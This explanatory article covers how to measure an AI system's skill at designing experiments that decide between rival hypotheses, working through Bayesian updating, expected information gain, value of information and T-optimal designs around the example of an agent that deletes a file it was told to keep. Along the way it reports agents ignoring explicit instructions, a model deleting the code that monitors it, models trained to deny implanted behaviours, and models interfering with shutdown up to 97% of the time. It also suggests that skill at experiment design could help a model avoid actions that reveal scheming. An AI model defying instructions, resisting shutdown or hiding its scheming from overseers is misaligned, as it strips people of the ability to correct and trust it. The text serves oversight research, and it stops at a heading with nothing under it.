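# Measuring how well AI systems design experiments that decide between hypotheses, and what this means for safety

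## What a discriminating experiment is and why its design bears on safety

A discriminating experiment is a test whose outcome should differ depending on which of several rival hypotheses is true. Design skill is the ability to find or choose such experiments using few resources. It is separate from the ability to run experiments or interpret their results, since a researcher can do both correctly with an experiment that could never have decided between the hypotheses. Developers now build AI systems that plan and carry out investigations, including some into the behaviour of other AI systems, so people have begun to ask how much design skill these systems have and how a high level of it would affect safety.

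### A deleted file

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools and seeing the results of its actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder but keep the results file. Two files could fit that description, and the agent deletes the one the user wanted. Perhaps the agent misread an ambiguous instruction (H1). Or perhaps the rest of the conversation had made it clear which file the user meant, and the agent knowingly disregarded the instruction (H2).

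Cases like this do occur. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 56 of them the agent had failed to follow an explicit instruction. (People post the disasters and not the uneventful sessions, so these counts give no rate.)

It matters which hypothesis is true because the remedies differ. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* discusses a more serious deletion, in which a model removes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way round the filter, and the developer needs a stronger and more expensive safeguard. The post calls a harmful action a mistake if the system did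 not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, draws the same distinction in the transcripts of its own audits, asking whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and proceeded.

The simplest test is to ask the agent, which takes one message. The answer is weak evidence, because an agent that misread the instruction will probably say so, but an agent that ignored it may well also claim to have misread it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 language models with implanted behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models do not confess to when directly asked. The models were trained not to confess, so the result shows that denial is possible but not how common it is in ordinary models. Even a sincere answer may be uninformative.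 In a test built around an email about funding, described in *Why did my model do that?*, the model Kimi K2.5 sometimes acted as a whistleblower, and when asked for its reasons it endorsed many motives at once. Editing the scenario piece by piece showed that the ethical content mattered most, although ethics was not the motive the model cited most often.

A better test is to rerun the task with the instruction reworded to name the file by its full path. The deletions should mostly stop if H1 is true and continue at about the old rate if H2 is true. Because a language model's behavior varies from run to run, the investigator needs a batch of runs with the new wording and another with the original. This makes the comparison a controlled experiment, in which only the wording differs between the batches. The test takes perhaps an hour, but it is possible only if somebody saved the transcript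 and a snapshot of the folder.

The third option is a month-long internal audit of the agent's logs, its permissions and the habits of the team that uses it. Engineers would learn a good deal, for instance that the agent deletes things too freely and that people write sloppy instructions, but most of these findings would be about equally likely under H1 and H2. They might still find a line in the agent's written reasoning that decides the case, but only by luck, because nobody designed the audit to distinguish between the two hypotheses.

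### One update, worked through

Probability makes the comparison exact. A hypothesis here is a claim definite enough to give each possible outcome of a test a probability, called the likelihood. The prior is the investigator's probability for a hypothesis before the test, and the posterior is the probability afterwards.

Suppose the investigator starts with a prior of 25% for H2 and 75% for H1. A lean towards the innocent explanation is reasonable: *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have benign causes, though its authors picked the ten to make that point. The odds on H2 are then 1 to 3. Now the investigator reruns the task once with the full path in the instruction. Say the chance of another deletion is 0.8 under H2 and 0.1 under H1 (agents do slip up even when the wording is clear). The agent deletes the file again. Bayes's rule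 gives

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood under H2 ÷ likelihood under H1) = 1/3 × 0.8/0.1 = 8/3,

which is a probability of 8/11, or about 73%, for H2. Had the agent kept the file, the likelihoods would have been 0.2 and 0.9, and the probability of H2 would have dropped to about 7%. Both outcomes move the investigator a long way, which is what one wants from a test.

Asking the agent is a much worse way to tell the hypotheses apart. If the agent would say "I misread the instruction" with probability 0.9 under H1 and 0.75 under H2, hearing that answer lowers the probability of H2 only from 25% to 22%.

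The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which a result changes the odds between two hypotheses. *Weight of Evidence*, a survey by the statistician I. J. Good, gives the rule that the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence equals the final log-odds. With logarithms to base 2, the weight is measured in bits. The repeated deletion multiplied the odds by 8, so it carries 3 bits in favour of H2. The agent's excuse multiplied the odds on H1 by 1.2, so it carries about a quarter of a bit in favour of H1.

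Weights add up when the results are independent given each hypothesis. Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, which adds one bit, and any other result multiplies those odds by 4/5, which subtracts about a third of a bit. Unlike throws of a die, repeated answers from one agent to the same question are not independent in this sense, so asking a dozen times cannot make up for a weak test.

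The values 0.8 and 0.1 are guesses. Another investigator might choose 0.6 and 0.2, which would leave H2 at 50% after the same result. The result would still favor the same hypothesis, but less strongly. I. J. Good thought that people could often judge the ratio of two likelihoods more easily than either one alone, at least in legal cases, where both tend to be tiny.

Researchers can also calculate the weight of evidence they expect from an experiment before running it. Good (1979), who was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that Turing judged a codebreaking procedure in advance by its expected weight of evidence. This measure was a forerunner of expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment will bring.

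### Platt's method and Duhem's objection

The biophysicist John Platt made a well-known modern case for organising scientific work around such tests. In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) asked why some fields move so much faster than others and attributed the difference to method. He thought scientists in the fast fields regularly devised alternative hypotheses, designed a crucial experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, carried it out so as to get a clean result, and repeated the process with the hypotheses that remained. He took the crucial experiment from Francis Bacon and the advice to hold several hypotheses at once from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, since a person with only one becomes attached to it.

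Platt's clearest example comes from chemistry. If the bonds in benzene alternate, there should be five disubstituted derivatives, and if they are all equivalent, there should be three. Chemists found three, so they could decide between the hypotheses by counting, without any precise measurement. Platt also retold a remark by the physicist Leo Szilard about how cells make proteins. Szilard said that someone who does one stupid experiment a year may need fifty years to find out, but that there are only about five ways it could work, and a few experiments would tell them apart. For daily use, Platt recommended asking anyone who describes an experiment what hypothesis it disproves.

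Platt cited admired successes but did not compare fields that used his method with similar fields that did not, so he had little evidence that the method explains why some fields progress faster. A later assessment, *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, reports that his ideas had wide influence, from ecology to psychology, but also drew severe criticism for his idealised model fields and his history, though poor history would not make his advice bad.

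Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science who died in 1916, raised a deeper objection long before Platt's article. He denied that physics has any crucial experiments. His example in *Physical Theory and Experiment* was the test that had supposedly settled the nature of light. Newton's optics implies that if light consists of projectiles, it travels faster in water than in air. If light is a wave, it should travel more slowly in water, and Foucault found that it does. Duhem replied that the projectile hypothesis predicts faster travel in water only when combined with many other hypotheses, such as those about the forces on the projectiles, so the experiment shows only that at least one of them is false. He added that excluding one hypothesis establishes its rival only if there are no other candidates, and a physicist can never be sure of that. After Foucault's measurement,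 Maxwell offered a different account, in which light is an electrical disturbance.

Both halves of the objection apply to the deleted file. The rewording test depends on the new wording changing only how clear the instruction is. But an instruction that gives the full path may also sound more insistent, and an agent that ignores casual requests might obey insistent ones. It would then keep the file, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it had misread the original instruction.

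A Google DeepMind team ran into this problem in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which investigated reports that models working through maths problems resist being shut down before they finish. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, was plainly instructed to allow the shutdown, it complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the team rewrote the instruction to say that shutdown took precedence over the maths, compliance rose to 100%. They concluded that ambiguous instructions were a simpler explanation than self-preservation. But the rewrite also told the model to keep issuing the command that triggers the shutdown, so two things had changed. A commenter suggested that a model might see that avoiding shutdown would serve its goal, yet give more weight to an explicit order. We would also expect 100% compliance if that were true, so the test cannot distinguish this hypothesis from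 ambiguity.

Other wordings gave different results. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Wording clearly matters a great deal, so testing a single rewording settles little.

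The file reports also contain a hypothesis that nobody listed. In 28 of the 56 cases of unfollowed instructions, Zhong and colleagues found that the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context, the text a model has in front of it, when the software condensed a long session. Such an agent neither misread the instruction nor defied it. If the task is rerun in a fresh, short session with the full path, the file survives, which seems to support H1. The batch with the original wording shows that this conclusion is mistaken, because the file survives there too.

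So Duhem's point is a reason to design experiments more carefully, and the calculation can account for some of the problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something is wrong with the rerun, in which case a deletion has a 50% probability under either hypothesis. The likelihoods are then 0.74 and 0.18 instead of 0.8 and 0.1, and the repeated deletion is worth about 2 bits, not 3. A different test with different weak points helps more. The investigator could leave the instruction exactly as it was and take the second results file out of the folder, which removes the ambiguity without adding any emphasis. *Model Incrimination*, which studies how to tell whether a model's alarming behaviour reflects bad intent, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of proof, because nobody has the true answer to check against.

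### Two claims about safety

Oversight means people, with or without AI help, finding out what an AI system does and why, and correcting it. The inquiry into the deleted file is a small example, and it depended on choosing the right test. This is the basis for the claim that AI systems skilled at designing experiments help people oversee AI systems. There are far more transcripts than human investigators, and AI already does some of this work. Anthropic's CHIVE system looks for unexpected behaviour in transcripts and investigates each instance by editing the prompt and measuring what changes. It has run thousands of these investigations. Each also produces a written explanation, which Anthropic describes as often compelling, but Anthropic relies on the measured outcomes and does not treat the explanation as ground truth.

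The other claim is that skill at designing experiments is an early warning sign of the ability to scheme. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend while appearing to behave as they want. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines it similarly, as covert misalignment, where covert means concealed from human oversight. A system that can work out which observation would distinguish an honest mistake from defiance might also work out which of its own actions would reveal its scheming, and avoid them.

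The wording there is "ability", which refers to a capability (what a model can do when it tries) rather than a propensity (what it tends to do unasked). *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) calls scheming capabilities a first but incomplete warning sign, because a model can't scheme without them. Skill at designing experiments is further removed from scheming, since it would be at most one part of that capability. The two claims can both be true, in which case a high score would be both good and bad news.

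### What a measurement has to settle

A score for design skill should measure how good the model's choice of test was, given the other available tests and the resources each one requires. Scoring only whether the model reached the right conclusion rewards lucky guesses. The score may also need to cover calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out to be true, because a model with badly wrong likelihoods will pick bad tests even when it chooses the best one by its own estimates.

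The designer also has to choose between an invented environment and a real incident. In an invented environment, the designer knows why the file disappeared and can compute which test was best. In a real incident, nobody knows the cause for certain, but real incidents are what people care about. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) criticizes many scientific benchmarks for avoiding this problem by rewarding a correct prediction in a single turn, with almost no investigation.

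When a model does badly, the measurement should show whether it never considered the dropped instruction, considered it but chose a useless test, or ran the right test and ignored the result. The last failure seems to be common. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces. A final score that counts ignored evidence as poor design will understate design skill.

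A low score may also reflect a poor prompt or missing tools. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and training to bring out a model's best performance, and without a serious attempt at it, a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Ordinary performance may be the relevant measure for a developer deciding whether to hand investigations to an agent as it stands, but a developer worried about scheming needs to know what the model could do at its best.

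## How to score one experiment by the information it should give

The weight of evidence measures a result that has already come in. To choose between tests, an investigator needs to score each one before running any of them. The usual score is the expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley introduced in 1956 in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. Lindley derived it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and intended it for experiments meant to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision.

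### From entropy to expected information gain

Shannon's entropy measures uncertainty. If one hypothesis has probability p and its only rival has the rest, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.811 bits at 25%, 0.469 bits at 10% and zero when the investigator is certain. The expected information gain of a test is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A single result can leave the investigator less certain than before, but the expected gain is never negative. For example, someone who is 90% sure of H1 and then sees a result nine times as likely under H2 ends up 50% sure of H1.

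There is a second way to write the same quantity. Bayes's rule implies that the posterior divided by the prior equals the likelihood divided by the overall probability of the outcome, so

expected information gain = average of log₂(posterior ÷ prior) = average of log₂(likelihood ÷ overall probability of the outcome).

The average is over hypotheses drawn from the prior and outcomes drawn from the distribution each hypothesis predicts. It equals the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the outcome reduces uncertainty about the hypothesis by as much, on average, as learning the hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

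With two hypotheses and a yes/no outcome, only three numbers matter. Let a and b be the probabilities of "yes" under H1 and H2, and let π be the prior for H2. The overall probability of "yes" is m = (1 − π)a + πb, and

expected information gain = h(m) − [(1 − π)h(a) + πh(b)].

The first term is how unpredictable the outcome is now. The bracket is how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew which hypothesis was true. A good test therefore has an outcome that the investigator cannot predict today but could predict if they knew the answer. A coin toss fails because knowing the answer doesn't help. (Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, apply this yes/no form to forecasting questions.)

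### Four tests of the deleted file

This example returns to the deleted file, where the agent either misread the instruction (H1) or knowingly disregarded it (H2). The priors are now even, so an experiment can yield at most 1 bit of information, and the likelihoods are slightly different from before. Effort is measured in arbitrary units, with asking the agent counted as one unit.

Suppose the agent would say "I misread the instruction" with probability 0.9 under H1 and 0.8 under H2. The overall probability of that answer is 0.85, and the expected gain is

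h(0.85) − ½[h(0.9) + h(0.8)] = 0.610 − ½(0.469 + 0.722) = 0.014 bits.

Rewording the instruction and rerunning the task costs 2. If the agent deletes the file again with probability 0.1 under H1 and 0.9 under H2, the gain is h(0.5) − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, nearly forty times as much.

In a better design for the month-long audit, engineers would search the agent's logs for signs that it had identified the right file before deleting it. If the probability of finding such signs is 0.02 under H1 and 0.98 under H2, the gain is 1 − h(0.02) = 1 − 0.141 = 0.859 bits, at a cost of 40.

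Finally, the investigator could run the reworded task three times, using 6 units. All three runs agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.730), which moves the odds to 729 to 1 and leaves 0.015 bits of uncertainty. The other 27% of the time, the runs split two to one, which moves the odds to 9 to 1 and leaves 0.469 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.73 × 0.015 + 0.27 × 0.469 = 0.138 bits, so the gain is 0.862 bits. Three reruns give slightly more information than the audit and use less than a sixth as many units. Each rerun adds less than the one before, with gains of 0.531, 0.211 and 0.120 bits.

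All of this assumes that the reruns are independent once the true hypothesis is fixed, but reruns that share a flaw are not. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the full path sounds so insistent that even a defiant agent obeys it. In that case the agent deletes the file only 10% of the time under either hypothesis. Because the flaw is in the wording, it affects all the reruns or none of them. One rerun now gives 0.334 bits and three give 0.529. Even unlimited reruns would give only 0.610 bits, because knowing the exact deletion rate would not show whether a low rate came from a misreading or from the insistent wording. The audit doesn't use the wording, so it still gives 0.859 bits. The apparent tie between the audit and the reruns therefore depended on the independence assumption, which the investigator would have to defend.

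### Where other scores disagree

Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, compared the main scores that psychologists and statisticians have proposed. Each score averages the usefulness of the possible answers but defines usefulness differently. Diagnosticity uses the answer's likelihood ratio, inverted if it is below 1. Probability gain is the increase in the chance of naming the right hypothesis, for someone who always names the more probable one. Absolute belief change, which Nelson calls impact, is how far the answer moves a hypothesis's probability. It equals probability gain when two hypotheses start equally likely, so the table has one column for both.

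| Test | Cost | Information gain (bits) | Bits per unit of cost | Probability gain | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent | 1 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.05 | 1.26 |
| One reworded rerun | 2 | 0.531 | 0.266 | 0.40 | 9 |
| Three independent reruns | 6 | 0.862 | 0.144 | 0.472 | 535 |
| Redesigned audit | 40 | 0.859 | 0.021 | 0.48 | 49 |

The three reruns score slightly higher than the audit on information gain and slightly lower on probability gain. Probability gain depends only on how often the investigator picks the right hypothesis, which is 98% of the time with the audit and 97.2% with the reruns. Information gain is based on entropy, so it also reflects the extra certainty when all three reruns agree and the investigator is 99.9% sure. On diagnosticity, the reruns score eleven times as high as the audit because one very large ratio dominates the average.

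Nelson's main objection to diagnosticity is this sensitivity to large ratios. If one possible answer would rule out a hypothesis, its likelihood ratio is infinite, and so is the score of the whole test, however rare that answer is. Nelson recorded the features of about 500 people walking across a university campus and asked which feature would best reveal a passer-by's gender. Hair length led to a correct guess 93% of the time, compared with 59% for asking about a beard and 52% for a skirt. Yet the beard and skirt questions both had infinite diagnosticity, because no woman in the sample had a beard and no man wore a skirt. Someone investigating the deleted file could make the same mistake by searching for an open confession in the agent's written reasoning. If a confession appears in a thousandth of cases under H2 and never under H1, the search has infinite diagnosticity but an expected gain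 of only 0.0005 bits.

Information gain and probability gain can also differ much more than they do in the table. In one of Nelson's cases, the first hypothesis has a prior of 70%. Test A comes out positive 57% of the time if that hypothesis is true and never if it is false. A positive result proves the first hypothesis and a negative one leaves the odds even, so neither gives the investigator a reason to change the original guess. The probability gain is therefore zero, although the information gain is 0.28 bits. Test B comes out positive 95% of the time under the first hypothesis and 56% under the second. It gives only 0.16 bits, but a negative result would change the guess, so the test raises the overall chance of being right by ten percentage points.

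Studies of how people choose questions don't settle which score to use. In Nelson's experiment, 32% of participants ranked four questions exactly as information gain does, 27% as probability gain does, and nobody as diagnosticity does, but *Experience Matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) concluded that people optimise probability gain. Statisticians have not settled on one measure either, as *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) points out. *Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification* (Hainy, Price and colleagues, 2019) calls mutual information the most popular Bayesian criterion for choosing between rival statistical models. T-optimality, the best-known classical criterion, usually requires the designer to assume that a particular model is true.

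### What the answer is worth to a decision

A developer choosing a safeguard may care less about bits than about avoiding the wrong choice. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in the early 1960s, and Ronald Howard, in 1966, worked out how to value information for such decisions. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best action after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff of the best action without it. *Changes in Utility as Information* defines expected information as this difference.

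Suppose the developer can install either a simple filter or a strong safeguard. Installing the safeguard results in a loss of 20 units if the agent merely misread the instruction, and relying on the filter results in a loss of 100 if the agent was defiant (H2). With even priors, the expected loss is 10 for the safeguard and 50 for the filter, so the developer would install the safeguard. The filter is the better choice only if the probability of H2 is below one in six.

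Asking the agent then has a positive information gain but no value, because no possible answer would change the decision. Even if the agent says it misread the instruction, which lowers the probability of H2 to 47%, the developer still installs the safeguard.

One rerun does better. If the file survives, the probability of H2 is 10%, and the developer installs the filter, with an expected loss of 10. If the agent deletes the file again, the developer chooses the safeguard, with an expected loss of 2. The rerun lowers the average loss from 10 to 6, so it is worth 4 units and costs 2. Two independent reruns are worth 7.6 and cost 4, three are worth 8.3 and cost 6, and the audit is worth 8.8 and costs 40. The best plan on this list is two reruns, for a net benefit of 3.6. The developer could not have used expected information gain to decide to stop at two, because it does not convert bits into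 units of cost.

The value of information depends on the payoffs, which differ between developers. Expected information gain is the value of information when the payoff is the logarithm of the probability that the investigator ends up assigning to the true hypothesis. It suits general measurements of design skill, where no decision has been specified. When a particular decision matters, it makes sense to report the value of information for that decision too, because a model could score well on expected information gain by choosing tests whose results wouldn't change the decision.

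### Cost and fixed budgets

Dividing the expected information gain by the cost of the test accounts for cost without putting a value on the decision. A single rerun has the highest ratio, at 0.266 bits per unit of cost, and the audit scores only slightly better than asking the agent. The ratio is a reasonable guide when every test costs little compared with the budget, but it can mislead when one useful test takes up most of the budget.

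Suppose the investigator has 40 units, and the software replays the agent's behaviour exactly, so a second rerun would only repeat the first. If the investigator chooses by bits per unit, they start with the rerun, which leaves 38 units, too few for the audit. They can still ask the agent, which brings the total to about 0.54 bits and leaves 37 units unused. The audit alone would have given 0.859 bits.

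Choosing tests by information per unit of cost can lose far more than this. With a budget of 1, a test that gives 0.002 bits for 0.002 units has a better ratio than one that gives 0.9 bits for the whole budget, but buying the first leaves too little for the second. Ignoring cost doesn't solve the problem, because one expensive item can then use up a budget that would have bought many cheap ones of better value, as *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) points out. Picking each test after seeing the last result doesn't necessarily help either. *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (2021) proves that, in a search for the best setting of an unknown system, choosing by expected improvement per unit of cost can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*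 (2024) attributes this to spending too much on cheap settings of little value.

The standard remedy is to build a set of tests by ratio, skipping any that no longer fit, then compare the whole set with the best single test within the budget and take whichever is better. In the example this picks the audit. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization*, proved that the procedure always achieves at least 42.9% of the best possible value, and that no higher guarantee holds. A version that stops at the first test that would exceed the budget, instead of skipping it, guarantees only 35.8%. If no test uses more than a tenth of the budget, choosing by ratio alone guarantees about 59%.

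These guarantees require the value of a set of tests to be submodular, meaning that a test adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one. *Submodularity of the expected information gain in infinite-dimensional linear inverse problems* (2026) covers a class of problems in which expected information gain has this property. Expected information gain is also submodular whenever the outcomes are independent given the hypothesis, as with the shrinking returns from reruns described above.

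A procedure that adds one test at a time can fail for controlled experiments. A batch of runs with the new wording and a batch with the original wording may each reveal little alone, so each is worth more when the other is included. The procedure can leave out both, and a benchmark that uses it to find the "best" design would then penalise a model for proposing a proper control. It is safer to treat a batch and its control as a single item and count the resources they use together.

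### Estimating the gain by simulation

The file example needs only a few likelihoods, but most hypotheses are less precise. "The agent disregards instructions" might mean in 30% of sessions or in 90%, and an outcome might be a measurement on a continuous scale. In such cases, there is rarely an exact formula for the expected information. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, write that information-based criteria were largely intractable half a century ago, and that faster computers and better algorithms have made them practical.

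The basic method is the nested Monte Carlo estimator, which takes an average over random draws inside another such average. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to score experiments in simulated worlds.

1. Draw a possible truth θ from the prior. It may be a hypothesis together with its unknown rates.
2. Simulate an outcome y of the experiment, as if θ were true.
3. Compute the likelihood of y under θ.
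4. Draw M new possible truths from the prior, compute the likelihood of y under each, and take the average. This estimates the overall probability of y.
5. Take the logarithm of the likelihood from step 3 divided by the average from step 4.
6. Repeat all this N times and average the results.

In symbols, with θₙ and yₙ from steps 1 and 2 and θ′ₙₘ for the new draws in step 4,

estimate = (1/N) Σₙ log₂ [ p(yₙ | θₙ) ÷ (1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | θ′ₙₘ) ].

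The estimate is biased for any finite M. Random error in step 4 goes through a logarithm, which an underestimate changes more than an overestimate of the same size, so on average the estimator overstates how much information an experiment should give. In the reworded rerun, the true value is 0.531 bits. The estimator returns an average of 1.27 bits with M = 1, which is more than the 1 bit there was to gain, 0.58 with M = 10, and about 0.536 with M = 100. Raising N does not reduce this bias. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, showed in experiments that with M held fixed, the estimate converges to a wrong value as the number of samples grows.

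An accurate estimate therefore takes a lot of computation. Scoring one experiment takes about N × M likelihood calculations, which is a million when N = 10,000 and M = 100. Comparing a thousand candidate experiments would then take a billion. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N + 1/M². For large computing budgets, the best split makes M proportional to the square root of N, and the typical error is then inversely proportional to the cube root of the computation. Ten times the accuracy takes a thousand times the computation, compared with a hundred times for an ordinary average.

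When an experiment has only a few possible outcomes, the program can avoid nesting by going through them one by one and using a single set of draws for all of them. The error then falls at the ordinary rate. Benchmark builders have good reason to prefer such experiments, since the reference values will take less computation and be more accurate. For other experiments, multilevel methods can remove the bias altogether. They express the answer for infinite M as a starting estimate plus an endless series of corrections, one for each doubling of M, then compute one correction chosen at random and weight it by the inverse of its probability of being chosen. *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (2020) uses this method to search for good designs with a finite expected amount of computation per sample.

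More computation can't correct a wrong model of the experiment. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the method is only as good as the match between the model and the process that produces the data, and that simple rules of thumb can be better when nobody can build an accurate model.

### Information regret

An expected gain of 0.531 bits may be the best that anyone could have done, or it may be a poor choice among excellent options. Information regret makes the comparison:

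information regret = expected gain of the best available experiment − expected gain of the chosen one.

If the investigator may choose among asking, one rerun and the audit, with no budget limit, the audit is best. The rerun then has a regret of 0.859 − 0.531 = 0.328 bits, and asking has a regret of 0.845 bits. If the budget is 2 units, the rerun is the best test within budget and its regret is zero. The same choice can look mediocre or perfect depending on the reference set, the list of experiments that count as available. A benchmark's regret scores can't be interpreted without that list and the budget.

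If the list of experiments leaves out good ones, the model's regret comes out too low. For example, if the benchmark's designer had thought only of asking the agent and asking it twice, a model that proposed a rerun would have negative regret. Negative regret is a sign that the list is missing good experiments, and the designer can fix this by adding the model's proposal and rescoring every model. This problem comes up constantly with free-form proposals, because nobody can list every experiment that a clever investigator might think of. In a small simulated world, the designer can sometimes list every possible experiment, which gives regret a fixed meaning.

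A long list also causes a problem if the gains are estimates, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If a thousand experiments are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 bits, the top estimate will exceed the true value by about 0.16 bits on average. A model that chose perfectly would then appear to have a regret of 0.16 bits. Estimating the top experiment's gain again with fresh samples removes most of this error.

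Regret also depends on how much information the best available test would give. If that test gives 0.01 bits, no choice can have a regret above 0.01 bits, so an average over many such cases will make a careless model look skilful. Dividing the chosen test's gain by the best test's gain helps (the rerun achieves 62% of the audit's gain), but the ratio is unstable when the best gain is close to zero. It is more informative to build scenarios in which good tests give much more information than bad ones, and to report what a random choice would score.

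The scorer must also decide whose probabilities to use. Suppose a model wrongly assigns probability 1 to a defiant agent confessing when asked. Asking the agent is then an excellent test under the model's probabilities, but it gives almost no information under the scorer's. Regret computed from the scorer's probabilities combines errors in the model's probabilities with errors in its choice of test. Using the model's own stated probabilities isolates the choice, but lets a model with absurd probabilities score perfectly. Reporting both shows whether the probabilities or the choices need fixing. In a series of tests, the scorer should also update the probabilities after each result, because a test expected to give 0.531 bits at the start is expected to give only 0.211 once the investigator is 90% sure.

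## How to plan tests between rival models, and what happens when none is right

Many hypotheses leave some numbers to be estimated from data. For example, "the agent disobeys more as sessions get longer" doesn't specify how much more. Such a hypothesis is a statistical model, a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Rival models are harder to tell apart than fixed predictions because an investigator can adjust each model's parameters to fit the data.

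### A straight line against a curve

Suppose an evaluator varies the wording of an instruction from casual (x = −1) to emphatic (x = 1) and measures how far the agent departs from the instruction. One model predicts that the departure follows a straight line, a + bx, with a and b free. The other predicts that it follows the curve x², which is highest at both extremes.

The best way to estimate the slope of a line is to take half the measurements at each end, where a given amount of noise tilts the line least. But this design can't test whether the relationship is a line in the first place. The curve and the flat line y = 1 both equal 1 at each end, so no number of measurements there can distinguish them.

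Atkinson and Fedorov proposed T-optimality in 1975 to deal with this. The designer assumes that one model is true, with known parameters, and fits the rival to it as closely as possible. The best design is the one that leaves the largest average squared gap. Here the quantity to maximise is

T = min over a and b of Σₖ wₖ [xₖ² − (a + bxₖ)]²,

where wₖ is the share of measurements taken at xₖ.

| Shares at −1, 0, 1 | Best-fitting line | Gaps | T | Variance of the slope estimate (ends only = 1) |
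|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | y = 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | y = 2/3 | 1/3, −2/3, 1/3 | 2/9 | 1.5 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | y = 1/2 | 1/2, −1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |

No design can give a T above 1/4. Between −1 and 1, the line y = 1/2 is never more than 1/2 away from the curve, so its average squared gap is at most 1/4 wherever the evaluator measures. Dette and Titoff (2009) proved the general version in *Optimal Discrimination Designs*: the highest T any design can reach equals the square of the rival's smallest possible worst-case gap.

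T also determines how fast evidence builds up. If one hypothesis is true, the expected weight of evidence for it from one measurement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that hypothesis to its rival. With normally distributed noise, this equals T divided by twice the noise variance, in natural units (dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits). If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the optimal design yields 0.72 bits per measurement and equal thirds yield 0.64, so collecting 10 bits takes about 14 measurements with the optimal design and 16 with equal thirds. Getting the shares slightly wrong therefore adds only about two measurements, but leaving out the middle ruins the experiment.

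For outcomes that aren't normally distributed, such as whether a file was deleted, the designer can use the divergence itself instead of the squared gap. *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* (Dette, Guchenko and Melas, 2015) gives algorithms for this version.

A design that is good for testing can also be poor for estimating. In one of Dette and Titoff's examples, which compares a cubic curve with a line, some T-optimal designs use only three measuring points. Three points cannot determine the four coefficients of a cubic, so the evaluator could learn that the line is wrong but not which cubic is right.

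### Guessing the parameters wrong

T-optimality requires the designer to know the true curve before measuring it. Suppose the evaluator uses the best design for x², which measures at −1, 0 and 1, but the true curve is x³. At those points x³ equals x, so a straight line fits perfectly and T is zero.

Less extreme mistakes can also waste many measurements. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013), in *Robust T-Optimal Discriminating Designs*, compared two standard dose-response formulas, one of which adds a constant baseline to the other. They computed the best design for a baseline of −1/4, then supposed the true value was −1. For some values of another parameter, the design achieved less than 15% of the best possible T, so it would need about seven times as many measurements to provide the same evidence.

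The Bayesian fix is to put a prior on the parameters and maximise the average T, but this doesn't always give a robust design. If x² and x³ are equally probable, the highest average still comes from measuring at −1, 0 and 1. The easier case, x², dominates the average because its best T is 1/4, compared with only 1/16 for x³. Dette, Melas and Shpilev also study a maximin criterion, which divides each T by the best achievable for that curve and maximises the worst ratio. By that standard, equal numbers of measurements at −1, −1/2, 1/2 and 1 do much better, achieving 56% of the best T for x² and 90% for x³.

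Bayesian designs of this kind are hard to compute. A program usually replaces the prior with a list of parameter values, and each value adds another comparison between models. There can easily be more than 100 comparisons, but Atkinson and Fedorov's algorithm fails with more than five, as Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2018) note in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs*. They developed a faster method that handled over 240.

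### Several models at once

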